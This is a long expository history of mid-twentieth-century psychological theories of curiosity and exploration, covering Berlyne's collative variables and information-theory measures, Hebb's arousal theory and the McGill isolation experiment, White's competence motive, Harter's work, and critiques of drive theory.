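A person may look much longer at one of two equally new pictures, so Berlyne grouped novelty with surprisingness, incongruity, complexity and several similar properties. He called them collative variables because each depends on comparing, or collating, one thing with another. For example, a sound is surprising only to a listener who expected something else, whereas its loudness doesn't depend on what came before it.

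A surprising event contradicts an expectation that an earlier event raised. In an incongruous stimulus, one part contradicts an expectation that another part raises, as in a drawing of one animal's head on another's body. Complexity increases with the number, variety and irregularity of the parts. Berlyne distinguished all of these from physical properties such as brightness, and from a stimulus's connection with biological benefit or harm.

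In an experiment published in 1958, Berlyne showed adults two drawings of animals side by side in ten trials of ten seconds each, with 20 seconds between trials. The drawing on one side stayed the same throughout, while the drawing on the other side changed each time. Half the subjects had the repeated drawing on the left and half on the right, so a habit of looking to one side could not produce the result. An observer who did not know which drawings were on show timed the subjects' eye movements. As the trials went on, people spent less time looking at the repeated drawing and more looking at the changing one, though they had no special reason to attend to either. Berlyne had set the difference in novelty himself, so he did not have to infer it from where they looked.

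Berlyne and his colleagues tested the effects of complexity in several ways. In one, the subject used a switch to get 0.14-second glimpses of a picture, taking as many as he liked before asking for the next one. People consistently spent longer on the more complex or irregular of two simple figures. With much more elaborate figures, looking time rose to a maximum and then fell when the complexity became extreme. The maximum differed considerably between individuals and between groups.

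### Conflict, and curiosity in bits

Berlyne suspected that all the collative variables work through conflict, by which he meant the nervous system starting incompatible reactions at once. An animal that meets a strange object may begin both to approach it and to back away. Its brain has to let one reaction go ahead and restrain the others, but cannot choose well without more information, which the animal can get by exploring. In his 1966 article Berlyne defined curiosity as the discomfort of lacking information.

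Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948, offered a way to measure how much someone does not know. The measure is entropy, and its unit is the bit:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome. Four equally likely outcomes have a probability of 0.25 each and contribute 0.5 bits each, for a total of 2 bits. This is also the number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to find out which had happened. If the probabilities are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the likely outcome contributes about 0.36 bits and each unlikely one about 0.33, for a total of about 1.36. There are still four outcomes, but a person who knows these probabilities is less uncertain, because she can guess right seven times in ten.

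The same mathematics gives a measure of surprise. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 0.7 carries about 0.51 bits and one with a probability of 0.1 carries about 3.32. When the odds are uneven, people are less uncertain beforehand, but a rare outcome surprises them more.

Berlyne tested this with literary quotations. His subjects read each quotation with the names of two or three possible authors below it and a number beside each name. He told them the number showed how many of 100 schoolteachers had chosen that author. People were more curious when there were three names than when there were two, and more curious the more evenly the teachers' votes were spread. Entropy rises with both the number of names and the evenness of the votes. With an even split, two authors give 1 bit and three give about 1.58. If 90 of the teachers had agreed on one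 of two authors, the entropy would be about 0.47.

This was Berlyne's best answer to the charge of circular explanation, since he could calculate the uncertainty before anyone had shown any curiosity. But he could calculate it only because he had given his subjects the odds. To calculate the entropy of a strange object for a rat, an experimenter would have to know what the rat thinks might happen and how likely it thinks each outcome is. Berlyne acknowledged that the calculations depend on assumptions.

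Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it also omits the strength of competing reactions, which Berlyne's theory required. In another experiment, he asked people which of a series of questions about invertebrate animals they most wanted answered. They were most curious about the better-known animals, about questions that surprised them, and about questions that attributed a highly unlikely trait to a species. Berlyne had predicted the preference for familiar animals, arguing that a familiar concept calls up more and stronger associations, and so more conflict between them.

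Familiarity therefore increased people's interest in a question, although it reduced a rat's interest in an object. Conflict could explain both results, but only if someone could measure it directly. Berlyne's laboratory began by measuring the galvanic skin response, a brief electrical change in the skin of the palm or sole. The response was larger with more conflict, and it shrank when the same picture appeared repeatedly.

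He also tested whether resolving uncertainty is rewarding, as drive reduction requires. His subjects saw a blurred picture and could press a key to replace it. In preliminary results, they were more likely to press when the key brought a clear version of the same picture than when it brought a clear picture of something else. If they had only wanted to see something new, they should have pressed at least as often for a different picture. The clear version was most rewarding after moderate blur, when people could see enough to make several guesses but not enough to recognise anything.

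### Four kinds of curiosity, or two

In 1954 Berlyne divided curiosity into perceptual and epistemic. Perception relieves perceptual curiosity, which animals share with people, and gaining knowledge relieves epistemic curiosity. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) notes that by 1960 Berlyne himself thought the two closely related. In his theory both come from conflict, either between reactions to a stimulus or between beliefs. The division usefully separates a wish to look from a wish to know, but it does not identify different causes.

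His other division, between specific and diversive exploration, dates from 1960. In specific exploration, an animal or person seeks a missing piece of information from a source that can supply it. In diversive exploration, a bored animal or person seeks a suitable amount of novelty or variety from any source. Ady and colleagues point out that Berlyne applied these words to exploration and thought that diversive exploration had motives quite different from curiosity. Other writers later called this behaviour "diversive curiosity", although Berlyne had excluded it from curiosity, and some psychologists have since questioned whether it is a kind of curiosity.

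There is better evidence that this division separates exploration by its causes. Berlyne showed people two figures and asked which they wanted to see again. They tended to choose the more complex one if they had seen the figures for a second or less, and the simpler one if they had seen them for three seconds or more. He thought that a short look left them curious about the complex figure, while a longer look satisfied enough of that curiosity for them to choose by taste. In support of this, people rated the figures that attracted specific exploration as more "interesting" and those that attracted diversive exploration as more "pleasing". Several hours in monotonous surroundings also strengthened diversive exploration. An experimenter could therefore change what people chose by changing what they experienced beforehand.

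Under this division, Berlyne classed the monkeys that opened a door to look out and the rats that alternated between the arms of a maze as diversive explorers. Some of the best-known evidence for including curiosity on the list of drives therefore did not concern curiosity as he defined it.

Later research on personality blurred the divisions again. Wu reports that Litman and Spielberger, who developed questionnaires for these kinds of curiosity in 2003, found them "substantially correlated", meaning that people who are curious in one way tend to be curious in the others. But correlated traits can still change separately, as when dieting changes a person's weight but not their height, so the correlation does not prove that these kinds of curiosity have a common cause.

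### Hebb's single quantity

Donald Hebb, at McGill University in Montreal, wanted fewer drives and warned against adding more. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) recalls that he had earlier thought psychology needed none at all. Physiologists had found that nerve cells are active without outside stimulation, so he reasoned that the brain needed no separate source of energy and that psychologists had only to explain the direction of behaviour.

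Hebb had been impressed by what he saw in a city school, where the staff told more than 600 pupils, aged 6 to 15, that they did not have to work unless they wanted to. Pupils who disturbed others were sent out to play as punishment, and those who behaved well were given more work as a reward. Within a day or two, all the pupils found that they preferred working, within limits, and they learned more arithmetic than in earlier years. Hebb took this as evidence that people like to use their minds and need no drive to make them do so.

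An experiment at McGill changed his mind. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott paid male students $20 a day to lie on a bed and do nothing. The students wore translucent goggles, which kept them from seeing patterns, and gloves and cardboard cuffs, which kept them from feeling much. They got food when they asked for it and were content for perhaps four to eight hours, but then grew increasingly unhappy. In a preliminary trial the experimenters offered some of them a recording of a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, and a student might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Others repeatedly asked for an old stock-market report. One student who badly needed money left for a labouring job that paid $7 or $8 a day.

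Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reports that some students left after one day and others lasted six. Many had hallucinations, including one of a huge set of false teeth floating down a river on a raft.

Hebb was most troubled by what happened to the students' thinking. After four or five hours they reported that they could not follow a connected train of thought, and they did worse on problems and intelligence tests even when they showed no serious emotional change. If the brain organises its own activity, as Hebb had believed, their thinking should have stayed organised. He admitted that an exploratory drive would explain the students' craving for stimulation very well, so the craving did not itself require a new theory.

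The experiment took away more than stimulation, since the students were also alone, confined and idle, much as Butler's monkeys had been in their box. Later studies differed in their results. Lawes, in *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, sorted the published results into two groups and counted the McGill study among those that found marked after-effects.

Hebb's new explanation relied on recent work on the brain stem. Sensory signals reach the cortex along direct paths, which carry specific information, and through a diffuse network, which Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun had identified as an arousal system. Signals mix in this network and lose their content, but they keep the cortex active enough to use the information arriving along the direct paths. Hebb concluded that every sensory event has a cue function, which guides behaviour, and an arousal function, without which cues have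 no effect. The isolated students had lost most of their varied stimulation and the arousal that came with it.

Hebb then identified arousal with Hull's general drive. Both energise behaviour without directing it, and an animal needs both to learn. On this view, hunger, pain and sexual excitement might be different ways of raising one general state. Hebb offered this tentatively and allowed that the arousal system might have several parts with different functions.

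Unlike Hull, Hebb held that an increase in drive can be rewarding. He plotted the effectiveness of cues against arousal as an inverted U. At low arousal, more stimulation supports the activity of the cortex, and an animal tends to repeat whatever brought the stimulation, but at high arousal more stimulation disrupts the cortex, and the animal tends to repeat whatever reduces it. A mild threat or a puzzle can therefore attract someone whom a severe threat would repel. Hebb could thus place Harlow's puzzle-solving monkeys at the low end of the curve and the anxious rats of Hull's followers at the high end.

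Hebb's evidence for the falling side of the curve came from emergencies. A study of fires and floods found that only 12 to 25 per cent of adults responded intelligently, and that about as many were confused, hysterical or unable to move. Hebb used one curve for both how well people act and what they find rewarding, but this evidence is only about how well they act at high arousal. The two can differ, since someone may perform badly during a thrilling ride and still want another.

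### Drive reduction, much altered

Berlyne brought arousal into his own theory in *Conflict, arousal, and curiosity* (1960). When he began planning the book, he did not expect to end it by sketching "a highly modified form of drive-reduction theory". By then, drive reduction seemed full of faults, even as an explanation of the facts it was meant to cover.

In the new version, arousal replaced the drive. Conflict, novelty and surprise could raise it, as hunger and pain could, and an event was rewarding if it lowered arousal. Boredom was hard to explain this way, because a bored person seems to want more arousal. Berlyne proposed that monotony raises arousal too. He called the combined power of a stimulus's novelty, complexity, intensity and similar properties its "arousal potential", and held that arousal is lowest when this potential is intermediate. On this account, a bored student who asks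 for a stock-market report is still reducing his drive.

Hebb therefore held that the student's arousal was too low, while Berlyne held that it was too high. Both expected him to ask for the recording, so only a separate measure of arousal, taken from the skin, the muscles or the electrical activity of the brain, could show which of them was right. Berlyne's laboratory was using such measures by the 1960s, but he still thought that psychologists would have to refine the concepts of arousal and drive before they could say how far the two were the same.

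Any theory in which curiosity is unpleasant faced another difficulty. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, objected that the early accounts did not explain why people voluntarily seek out curiosity. A reader who picks up a detective story, for example, chooses to be kept in suspense. Berlyne's answer in 1960 was that people enjoy a moderate rise in arousal when they can count on prompt relief. This fits the detective story, but it makes the rise in arousal part of the attraction, which Hull's theory did not allow for.

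By 1966 Berlyne had moved further from Hull. He now supposed that, in diversive exploration, a stimulus is most rewarding when it increases arousal moderately, a view close to Hebb's. Walker (1980), in *Berlyne's theoretical contributions to psychology*, compared Berlyne's work with seven features of Hull's theory and concluded that Berlyne had dismantled and replaced all seven.

### Does an optimal level predict anything?

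William Dember and Robert Earl had proposed a related theory in 1957 that did not rely on physiology. They supposed that every stimulus has a level of complexity for a given individual, and that every individual has a preferred level. An animal spends most of its time with stimuli near that level, and especially with those slightly above it, which they called pacers. Experience with a pacer raises the preferred level, and the animal moves on to something more complex.

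The theory would be circular if an experimenter could learn a rat's preferred level of complexity only from what it chose. Dember and Earl avoided this by predicting the direction in which preferences would change. They could not say which pattern a rat would prefer at first, but any change should be towards the more complex pattern. With a colleague they tested rats in a maze with patterned walls, and nearly all the rats that changed their preference did so in that direction.

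Some observations of infants fit the idea that the preferred level of complexity rises with experience. Newborns look longer at a 2-by-2 checkerboard than at a 4-by-4 or 12-by-12 one. At eight weeks infants prefer a moderately complex board, and at 20 weeks they prefer a 24-by-24 one. Better eyesight does not fully explain the change, because eight-week-olds can already tell the finest board from plain grey. But older infants differ from younger ones in many ways besides having seen more patterns, so the change with age is weaker evidence than a change in one animal over a few days.

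The theory of optimal arousal was harder to test, because arousal depends on the state of the animal as well as on the stimulus. Hebb described a baby chimpanzee that welcomed two attendants but was terrified to see one of them wearing the other's coat. Berlyne would have called this an incongruity, and incongruity is supposed to attract. A defender of the theory can reply that this incongruity raised the infant's arousal too far, but without a separate measure of arousal, the only evidence for this is the infant's terror. Hebb conceded that mild threats and problems are not always rewarding, and wrote that "we still have to work out the rules for this formulation".

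A better test came about by accident, when Berlyne had to house some of his rats next to a room full of noisy counting equipment and the others in a quieter room. Each rat first spent 30 minutes in a box where the same stimulus, either a brighter light or a buzzer, came on every minute. Two bars then appeared for 15 minutes, and pressing one turned on the light or the buzzer for one second. The rats from the quiet room pressed more for the stimulus that had not come on during the first 30 minutes, while those from the noisy room pressed more for the familiar one.

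Berlyne had not expected this result. To explain it, he assumed that the noise had raised the rats' arousal, that a novel stimulus raises arousal more than a familiar one, and that moderate increases in arousal are the most rewarding. He chose these assumptions after seeing the result, so they were almost certain to fit it. But they also implied that rats should again prefer the familiar stimulus if he raised their arousal in some other way. To test this, he injected some rats with methamphetamine and others with salt water, and used changes of light as the reward. The table gives the average number of presses in 15 minutes.

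| Session | Stimulus | Methamphetamine | Salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Familiar | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Training | Novel | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| Test | Familiar | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| Test | Novel | 6.5 | 10.7 |

The prediction was correct. The drugged rats pressed about twice as often for the familiar light during training and only a third as often for the novel one. This result also counts against simply equating arousal with Hull's D, since the drugged rats should then have pressed more for both stimuli. The drug may have made the rats more afraid of new things, in which case curiosity and fear would explain the result just as well as a single scale of arousal does.

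Sheldon (1969) tested the hypothesis by changing the surroundings instead. Animals in an unfamiliar environment at first preferred a familiar stimulus to a comparable novel one. Once used to the environment, they preferred the novel stimulus, and when Sheldon increased the novelty again, their preference tended to return to the familiar. Sheldon controlled the novelty, so a theorist could not have adjusted it afterwards to fit the theory. However, fear could also explain the results, since it would fade as the animals settled in and return when the surroundings became strange again.

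In these experiments, psychologists could predict which way a preference would move when they raised or lowered arousal, but not how much novelty a particular animal would like best. In Berlyne's own data, the most attractive degree of complexity varied widely between people.

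## White's single motive for competence, 1959 to 1978

Robert White taught personality and clinical psychology at Harvard, and had earlier written a book that followed three people over several years. He was interested in exploration by rats and monkeys because he wanted to know how a helpless infant becomes a capable adult. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) argued that psychologists needed one new motive to explain exploration, manipulation and much else, and that this motive was not a drive.

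White began with the experiments of Montgomery, Harlow and Butler, and thought that what the animals learned was useful to them. A fed rat that wanders through a maze gets no food, but it finds its way better the next time it is hungry.

### The same complaint in psychoanalysis

White noticed that some psychoanalysts had become as dissatisfied with Freud as the experimenters were with Hull. In Freud's later theory, erotic and destructive instincts supply all the energy of the mind. The ego, the part that perceives, remembers and controls movement, has none of its own. To explain why a child piles up blocks, an analyst therefore had to trace the activity to sex or aggression. René Spitz, for example, classed grasping as aggression even when the baby showed no hostility.

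In the early 1940s the American analyst Ives Hendrick proposed an instinct to master, which he described as "an inborn drive to do and to learn how to do". He kept Freud's scheme and added a third instinct to it, just as proponents of an exploratory drive had added to the existing list of drives. Other analysts resisted the idea, including Otto Fenichel, who thought that a child enjoys mastering something because she no longer fears failing at it. White found this implausible because children play most when they are at ease.

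Heinz Hartmann was more cautious than Hendrick. He pointed out that children learn to perceive, talk and walk largely without conflict between their instincts and the world, but he still thought the energy for this came from the sexual and aggressive drives and could become "neutral". In a 1963 monograph, White placed himself between the two. He agreed with Hendrick that the energy had its own source, but did not want to call that source an instinct.

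### Why White would not call it a drive

White conceded that exploration resembles a drive in some ways. It is directed and persistent, and the chance to explore can reward learning. But hunger begins with a shortage in the body outside the nervous system, and nobody had found any such shortage in a well-fed rat entering a new maze. Hunger also ends in a consummatory act, eating, which completes the sequence and satisfies the drive. An exploring rat sniffs one corner and then another, and none of these acts ends its exploration as a meal ends hunger.

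The timing of the reward was a worse problem. If novelty arouses a drive, as Berlyne had proposed, a rat that turns left into an unfamiliar maze increases its drive. According to drive-reduction theory, it should learn to turn right instead. White concluded that anyone who accepts an exploratory drive must also accept that an increase in drive can be rewarding. Berlyne could answer that the drive falls again as the rat explores, but the rat could have avoided the increase by staying out of the maze.

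These differences do not prove that exploration is not a drive, because pain was on everyone's list and does not start from a shortage either. White's argument is stronger as a point about what the word "drive" means. A psychologist who calls exploration a drive gives up most of what made hunger different from any other reason for doing something. Many later writers were not persuaded, or did not notice. *Robert Winthrop White*, a short biography from Harvard University, says his paper emphasised that competence is "a fundamental human drive".

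### Competence, effectance and the feeling of efficacy

White used "competence" to mean an animal's capacity to deal effectively with its environment. Effectance is the motive that leads the animal to build this capacity when it has nothing more urgent to do, and the feeling of efficacy is the satisfaction it gets from having an effect. Suppose a baby shakes a rattle and hears it. Her urge to shake it is effectance, and her pleasure in making the noise is the feeling of efficacy. Her new skill with the rattle is part of her competence.

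Competence can grow through any motive. A child who works out how to open a biscuit tin because she is hungry becomes more competent, though effectance may have had little to do with it. Psychologists therefore cannot infer effectance from children's growing skill alone. White's 1963 monograph added a fourth term, the sense of competence, for a person's accumulated impression of what she can do. This differs from the feeling of efficacy, which accompanies a single act. White thought the feeling of efficacy was inborn and as basic as the pleasure of eating, though much less intense.

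The idea that people enjoy having effects predated White. Ryan and colleagues point out that Woodworth wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause" in 1918. But White wanted one motive behind many activities, in place of Woodworth's separate interests.

### The child at play

White's central example was a baby who has eaten and slept and is comfortable. She looks at a bright object, grabs it, puts it in her mouth, bangs it on the floor, drops it and searches for it. A psychologist using the 1958 list of drives would have to assign the looking to a visual exploration drive, the banging to a manipulation drive and the search to a curiosity drive. White thought this division arbitrary. Each act leads to the next, and the baby learns how they are connected, for instance that letting go of a thing makes it fall.

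White's best argument against the older theories was the example of grasping, in a passage reproduced by CYC-Net, an online network for people who work with children. Babies practise grasping, handling and letting go for a long time before they are good at it. The practice is "directed, selective, and persistent", so White did not think it was a random overflow of energy. He also argued that it could not depend on food or any other primary reward, because babies cannot use grasping to satisfy hunger until they have almost perfected it.

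This is a strong objection to the claim that food directly rewards each step of the learning. It is a weaker objection to secondary reinforcement, since a baby sees and touches many things while someone is feeding her. But a follower of Hull would still have to explain why she prefers some ways of touching to others, and why she goes on to new ones.

Effectance has no consummatory act, so White located the satisfaction in a whole series of dealings with an object. The motive itself is never used up, which Psych Web's teaching page *Competence Motivation* gives as one of the main differences between White's motive and Hull's drives. A child does still get bored with a particular rattle, and White thought this happened once the child could find nothing new to do with it. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* that White's effectance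 required novelty, a condition that recent writers on competence have dropped.

White also thought of effectance as a moderate motive that fills the waking time left over from hunger, pain and fear. When one of these becomes strong, it takes over the child's muscles and attention. He allowed that the order is sometimes reversed, as when a child absorbed in a game refuses to come to dinner. Babies have very little spare time at birth and more as they get older. In 1963 he inferred that a baby who is constantly hungry or distressed, perhaps because her mother is ill or rejects her, has no spare time to play and should be slower to learn how objects and people behave.

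White thought it was useful for the motive behind competence to be weak. A very hungry animal learns whatever gets it food and tends to ignore the rest, while one that investigates things at leisure learns more widely and already has the skill when it needs it. This matters most for mammals, especially humans, who are born able to do very little and have a long childhood in which adults feed and protect them. A baby who slept whenever she was not hungry would miss most of this chance to learn.

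### Does the single motive exclude anything?

White's proposal could replace all five of the drives psychologists had named by 1958, and he gave it an evolutionary function, which most of those drives lacked. But activities can share a function without sharing a motive. Eating, drinking and keeping warm all help an animal survive, but nobody infers a single survival drive from this. Psychologists separate hunger from thirst because they can raise one without raising the other to the same degree. A comparable test of effectance would be to keep monkeys away from puzzles for some hours and see whether they became more eager to look out of a window as well. White was reviewing other people's work and had no such experiment.

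The motive is also very broad. White listed grasping, crawling, walking, attention, perception, language and thinking among the activities it helps to produce. A child who plays is showing effectance, and if she stops, either a stronger drive has interrupted her or the toy has nothing new to offer. It is hard to think of anything a contented child might do that would not fit. The feeling of efficacy does not provide independent evidence of the motive, because in a rat or a baby the only sign of that feeling is usually the behaviour it is supposed to explain. White's account is therefore close to the circular explanation that Holt had ridiculed, although it relies on one very broad instinct instead of thousands of narrow ones.

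White could have answered that an experimenter can set an animal's hunger and the familiarity of the object beforehand, then see whether the animal plays when White predicts it will. His view of hunger even conflicts with Hull's, since Hull expected an extra need to energise exploration and White expected a strong one to interrupt it. The conflicting results from hungry rats gave him little support. Where hunger had increased exploration, White's defenders could say that it was too mild to interrupt anything, but this would be only an excuse unless they said in advance how much hunger is enough.

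A more distinctive prediction of White's theory is that it matters to an animal whether it causes an event itself. In a variant of Butler's loudspeaker experiment, one monkey could turn on the sounds with a lever while a second monkey, in another box, heard the same sounds at the same moments but had a lever that did nothing. If monkeys want only stimulation, as Butler came to think, the two should like their boxes equally. If they want to have effects, the monkey with the working lever should like its box better. That preference would be difficult to explain with a drive for stimulation, and its absence would count against effectance.

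By the same test, effectance fits Harlow's puzzles much better than Butler's window. A monkey that looks out of a window doesn't change anything outside, and a rat that walks into the other arm of a maze doesn't change the maze. To include these cases, White had to stretch his idea and count a change in what the animal sees as an effect the animal has produced. That makes effectance hard to tell apart from Butler's drive for stimulus change.

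White's theory also has difficulty explaining why people choose hard tasks. *Mastering uncertainty*, a 2022 paper on video games, credits White with introducing effectance to psychology but argues that several current theories of this family do not adequately explain why players choose games they may well lose. If the pleasure lies in having an effect, an easy game should provide more of it. Psych Web similarly argues that people who only want to feel competent are likely to exercise their old skills rather than learn new ones. White's condition of novelty partly answers this, since an effect that someone has produced a hundred times no longer gives much satisfaction. But a new game can also be easy, and White's theory does not clearly explain why a player would choose a difficult new game instead.

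### Harter divides the motive

White claimed that effectance was a single, undifferentiated motive only in infants and young children. He thought it wise to distinguish motives such as mastery, construction and achievement in adults, and believed these had all grown out of effectance. He did not say in detail how this happened or how to measure the result.

Susan Harter, an American developmental psychologist, took up both problems in 1978. She wanted to turn White's concepts into hypotheses that researchers could test on children of different ages, and she thought this would first require isolating the components of effectance at each age. She and Edward Zigler had already published a set of tasks in 1974 that separately measured how much children sought variety, how curious they were, whether they would master something for its own sake and whether they preferred a challenge.

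Harter also gave failure a much larger place. *A Qualitative Analysis of Emotional Facilitators in Exercise* presents White's basic model as a sequence in which effectance leads to an attempt at mastery, and a successful attempt leads to a feeling of efficacy. For a baby, success and having an effect are nearly the same. If she knocks a cup off her tray, the crash may delight her whether or not she meant to. A ten-year-old who gets a sum wrong has also produced a result, but it gives him no pleasure. Lintunen and colleagues treat these as two facets of competence: observing that one's action had some consequence, intended or not, and observing that one did well at an intended task. White's single term covered both, so he had little to say about a child who tries repeatedly and fails.

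In Harter's model, adults approve or disapprove of a child's attempts, and over time the child adopts their standards and begins to reward herself. This history shapes how competent she thinks she is and how much control she thinks she has over what happens to her, and these beliefs affect what she tries next. White had wanted to keep adults' rewards out of the explanation. He wrote in 1963 that a child who needs her mother's reward for doing things on her own is not independent at all. Harter's account makes some of that independence a product of earlier approval, which brings back part of the learning theory that White had hoped to do without.

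Harter tested the connection between challenge and pleasure in another 1978 study. Sixth-grade pupils chose anagrams from four levels of difficulty, some as a game and others for letter grades. Those playing the game tended to choose problems that were hard but within their reach. Those working for grades chose easier ones, showed less pleasure and expressed more anxiety. Harter now had evidence for the taste for challenge that White's theory had left unexplained, and had shown that an outside reward could suppress it.

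By the early 1980s Harter had also developed questionnaires. One scored children separately on curiosity, preference for challenge and wanting to work things out alone, and another asked them how competent they thought they were at schoolwork, at sport and with friends. Scores like these can show that a child enjoys hard problems but is not especially curious, a distinction White could not make with a single motive. The questionnaires explain less, however, than the anagram experiment, in which Harter changed the conditions and the children's choices changed with them. A child who says she likes difficult work will probably choose it, but her answer and her choice may be two signs of the same habit.

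## Why the growing list weakened the concept of drive, 1955 to 1975

White hoped to replace a list of drives with a single motive. Four years earlier, Hebb had thought that anyone who began listing separate drives would find it hard to stop before five (hunger, thirst, pain, sex and a maternal drive) and would then have to add exploration. But he described a good deal of behaviour that still did not fit any of these drives, and warned that "we must not multiply drives beyond reason".

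Most of Hebb's examples were of chimpanzees. Some panicked at a model of a human head. The sight of an anaesthetised chimpanzee frightened some animals and made others attack it. The Yerkes Laboratories had separated some infants from their mothers at birth and raised them in a nursery, so Hebb could be certain that they had never seen a snake. If they feared snakes, they could not have learned to by associating them with pain. Adolescents petted each other, and Nissen had found that this was independent of sexual activity.

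Even a drive already on the list did not always help explain behavior. Hebb described a female that was terrified of her first baby, ran away from it and never saw it again after the staff took it to the nursery. When she had a second baby, she picked it up promptly and fought anyone who tried to take it. Saying that her maternal drive was weak the first time and strong the second only redescribes what she did.

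Hebb also cited an unpublished experiment in which his McGill colleagues Mahut and Havelka let rats choose between a short, direct path to food and a longer, changeable one where the rats had to search for it. The rats very often took the longer path, although it delayed the food.

Hebb said he could not decisively refute drive theory. A determined theorist could add a drive for each of these cases. But a drive to avoid model heads would explain only one reaction to one kind of object, while hunger explains why a rat eats, runs to food, presses a lever for it and crosses an electrified grid to reach it.

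### Brown's objections

In 1961 Brown criticised the new drives in more detail, in defence of Hull's general drive, D. Young and Brown explain that he preferred to speak of different sources of drive rather than different drives. On this view, anyone who proposes another source has to say what condition produces it.

Brown complained that nobody had carefully specified the conditions that arouse an exploratory drive. Without knowing those conditions, an observer cannot tell which movements require such a drive. A rat that walks from one end of a box to the other may be attracted to the far end, may dislike the near end, or may simply be restless, and it would look the same in each case. Brown credited Berlyne with noticing a related oddity in what experimenters counted as exploring. They said a rat was exploring if it ran down an alley and sniffed an object at the end, but usually not if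 it stayed in the starting compartment and sniffed the walls, because it had not gone anywhere.

He also objected that experimenters chose the drive after seeing the behaviour. If an animal approached a strange object, they attributed this to curiosity, and if it stayed away, to fear. Brown allowed that not every claim about curiosity was this circular, but he thought its supporters had neither fully confronted the problem nor solved it. Berlyne's later experiment with methamphetamine avoids this problem, because he predicted how the drug would change the rats' preference before he gave it to them.

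Brown similarly complained that experimenters said novel objects arouse exploration but seldom measured novelty apart from exploration. This objection is serious for any claim about how novel a wooden block is to a rat, but less serious for most of Berlyne's early predictions, which required him to know only which of two objects was newer.

Brown also argued against Harlow that a view cannot make a monkey open the door that hides it, and that a drive to see would bring back drive reduction, because seeing would reduce that drive. He added that no experiment had completely ruled out a reduction in some kind of drive. This was true, but it is a weak defence of Hull, since it is hard to imagine an experiment that could rule it out.

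Brown thought Berlyne's theory was probably the most carefully constructed of the new ones, but he objected that its drive steered behaviour, which Hull's D does not do. He suggested that D alone might be enough to explain many experiments. A rat at the start of a maze cannot back up, so if it moves at all, it moves towards whatever the experimenter has put further on. This is plausible for a maze, but a rat in its own cage can go anywhere. According to *Stimulation Drives*, when experimenters put a new object into the cage, the rat quickly notices it and spends time touching and sniffing it. Its interest falls sharply within minutes and returns at once when the experimenter adds something else. Something other than Hull's D is directing the rat towards what is new, though it may be an inborn response to novelty rather than a drive.

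Brown also noticed that a rat stops anticipating food when the experimenter withholds the food, but stops being curious about an object when the object stays in place. This is a difficulty for Berlyne, who had modelled the fading of curiosity on extinction, because in his theory the rat loses interest even though it is rewarded each time it explores.

Brown concluded that it was far from certain that exploration required a special drive. He did not consider the experiments worthless, and he accepted that animals approach and investigate things of no biological use to them. His objections are strongest against Harlow's and Montgomery's practice of naming a drive after an activity. In Berlyne's case, they mainly show that Berlyne had moved further from Hull's theory than he had admitted.

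### More critics, and a list without entries

Sigmund Koch, who had written a long critique of Hull's system, had by then also objected to the new drives. Brown wanted them to meet the standards set for hunger, but Koch thought hunger was the wrong model. In a 1956 paper on "intrinsically" regulated behaviour, he argued that psychologists treated every act as a means to some end outside it. Those who proposed new drives kept this habit. On their account, a person absorbed in a puzzle was working to satisfy a puzzle drive, although nothing in the absorption itself suggested a further aim. But Koch relied largely on descriptions of his own absorption in work, which gave experimenters little to measure.

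In the early 1960s J. McVicker Hunt, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, compared naming drives to naming instincts, the practice that had discredited McDougall. He proposed that the motive lies in how an animal handles information, and that a mismatch between what it perceives and what it expects can make it explore. This gave one explanation for many activities, but Hunt, like Berlyne and Hebb, still had to say how much mismatch attracts an animal and how much frightens it.

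Other psychologists did without special drives by arguing that animals naturally use the capacities they have. Young and Brown give the example of a young bird, which makes considerable progress in flying before it uses flight to find food. Nissen argued that the sense organs, muscles and brain need to work. Woodworth, returning to the subject in 1958, held that an animal dealing with its surroundings needs no outside drive to keep it active. Ryan and colleagues report his argument that an animal whose anxiety was stronger than its tendency to explore would be paralysed in any new situation. This is a good reason to expect animals to explore, but an experimenter cannot use it to predict when a particular animal will do so. Also, if every capacity brings its own motive, there are as many motives as capacities.

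Psychologists kept adding drives despite the critics. Keith Hayes (1962) proposed a whole class of them in *Genes, Drives, and Intellect*, a synthesis of recent work on heredity, motivation and intelligence. He held that the intelligence people display is an accumulation of learned facts and skills, and that what they inherit is a set of "tendencies to engage in activities conducive to learning", which he called experience-producing drives. Suppose two children can learn equally well, but only one keeps taking things apart and asking questions. By the age of ten, that child will know more and score higher on a test.

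Hayes even assumed that people do not differ in their capacity to learn. Bouchard and Johnson (2020), in *Keith Hayes' Experience-Producing Drives*, defend much of his theory but doubt this assumption, because researchers have since found genetic influences on several simple kinds of learning, including eyelid conditioning and fear learning.

Hayes did not try to list his experience-producing drives, and Bouchard and Johnson think that listing them may be neither necessary nor possible. His proposal therefore had even fewer limits than the 1958 list. Harlow's manipulation drive concerned handling things, but any inclination that leads someone to learn something could count as an experience-producing drive, and people learn something from almost every activity.

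But Hayes also had two ideas that earlier authors had lacked. One was that heredity might show how the drives group together. The relevant statistic, now called a genetic correlation, measures how far the same genetic differences affect two traits. If the genes that make some mice explore more also make them press more for light, there is reason to assign both activities to one drive, and if different genes are involved, there is reason to separate them. Grouping drives by shared genes is better than dividing them by apparatus, although genes can affect two activities together for reasons unrelated to motivation, such as better eyesight.

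Hayes also thought that many of these drives appear at a suitable stage of life and fade once the animal has learned what they help it learn. An experimenter could test this by letting some young animals master a skill while denying others of the same age the chance. If Hayes was right, the animals that mastered the skill should lose interest in it sooner.

### What the defenders could measure

In *Stimulation Drives*, Butler defended the view that animals have a drive for something beyond food, water, sex and relief from pain. He relied on more than the fact that monkeys look out of windows, arguing that a drive should grow when an animal goes without what it wants, decline as the animal gets it, influence the animal's choices and allow it to learn new tasks.

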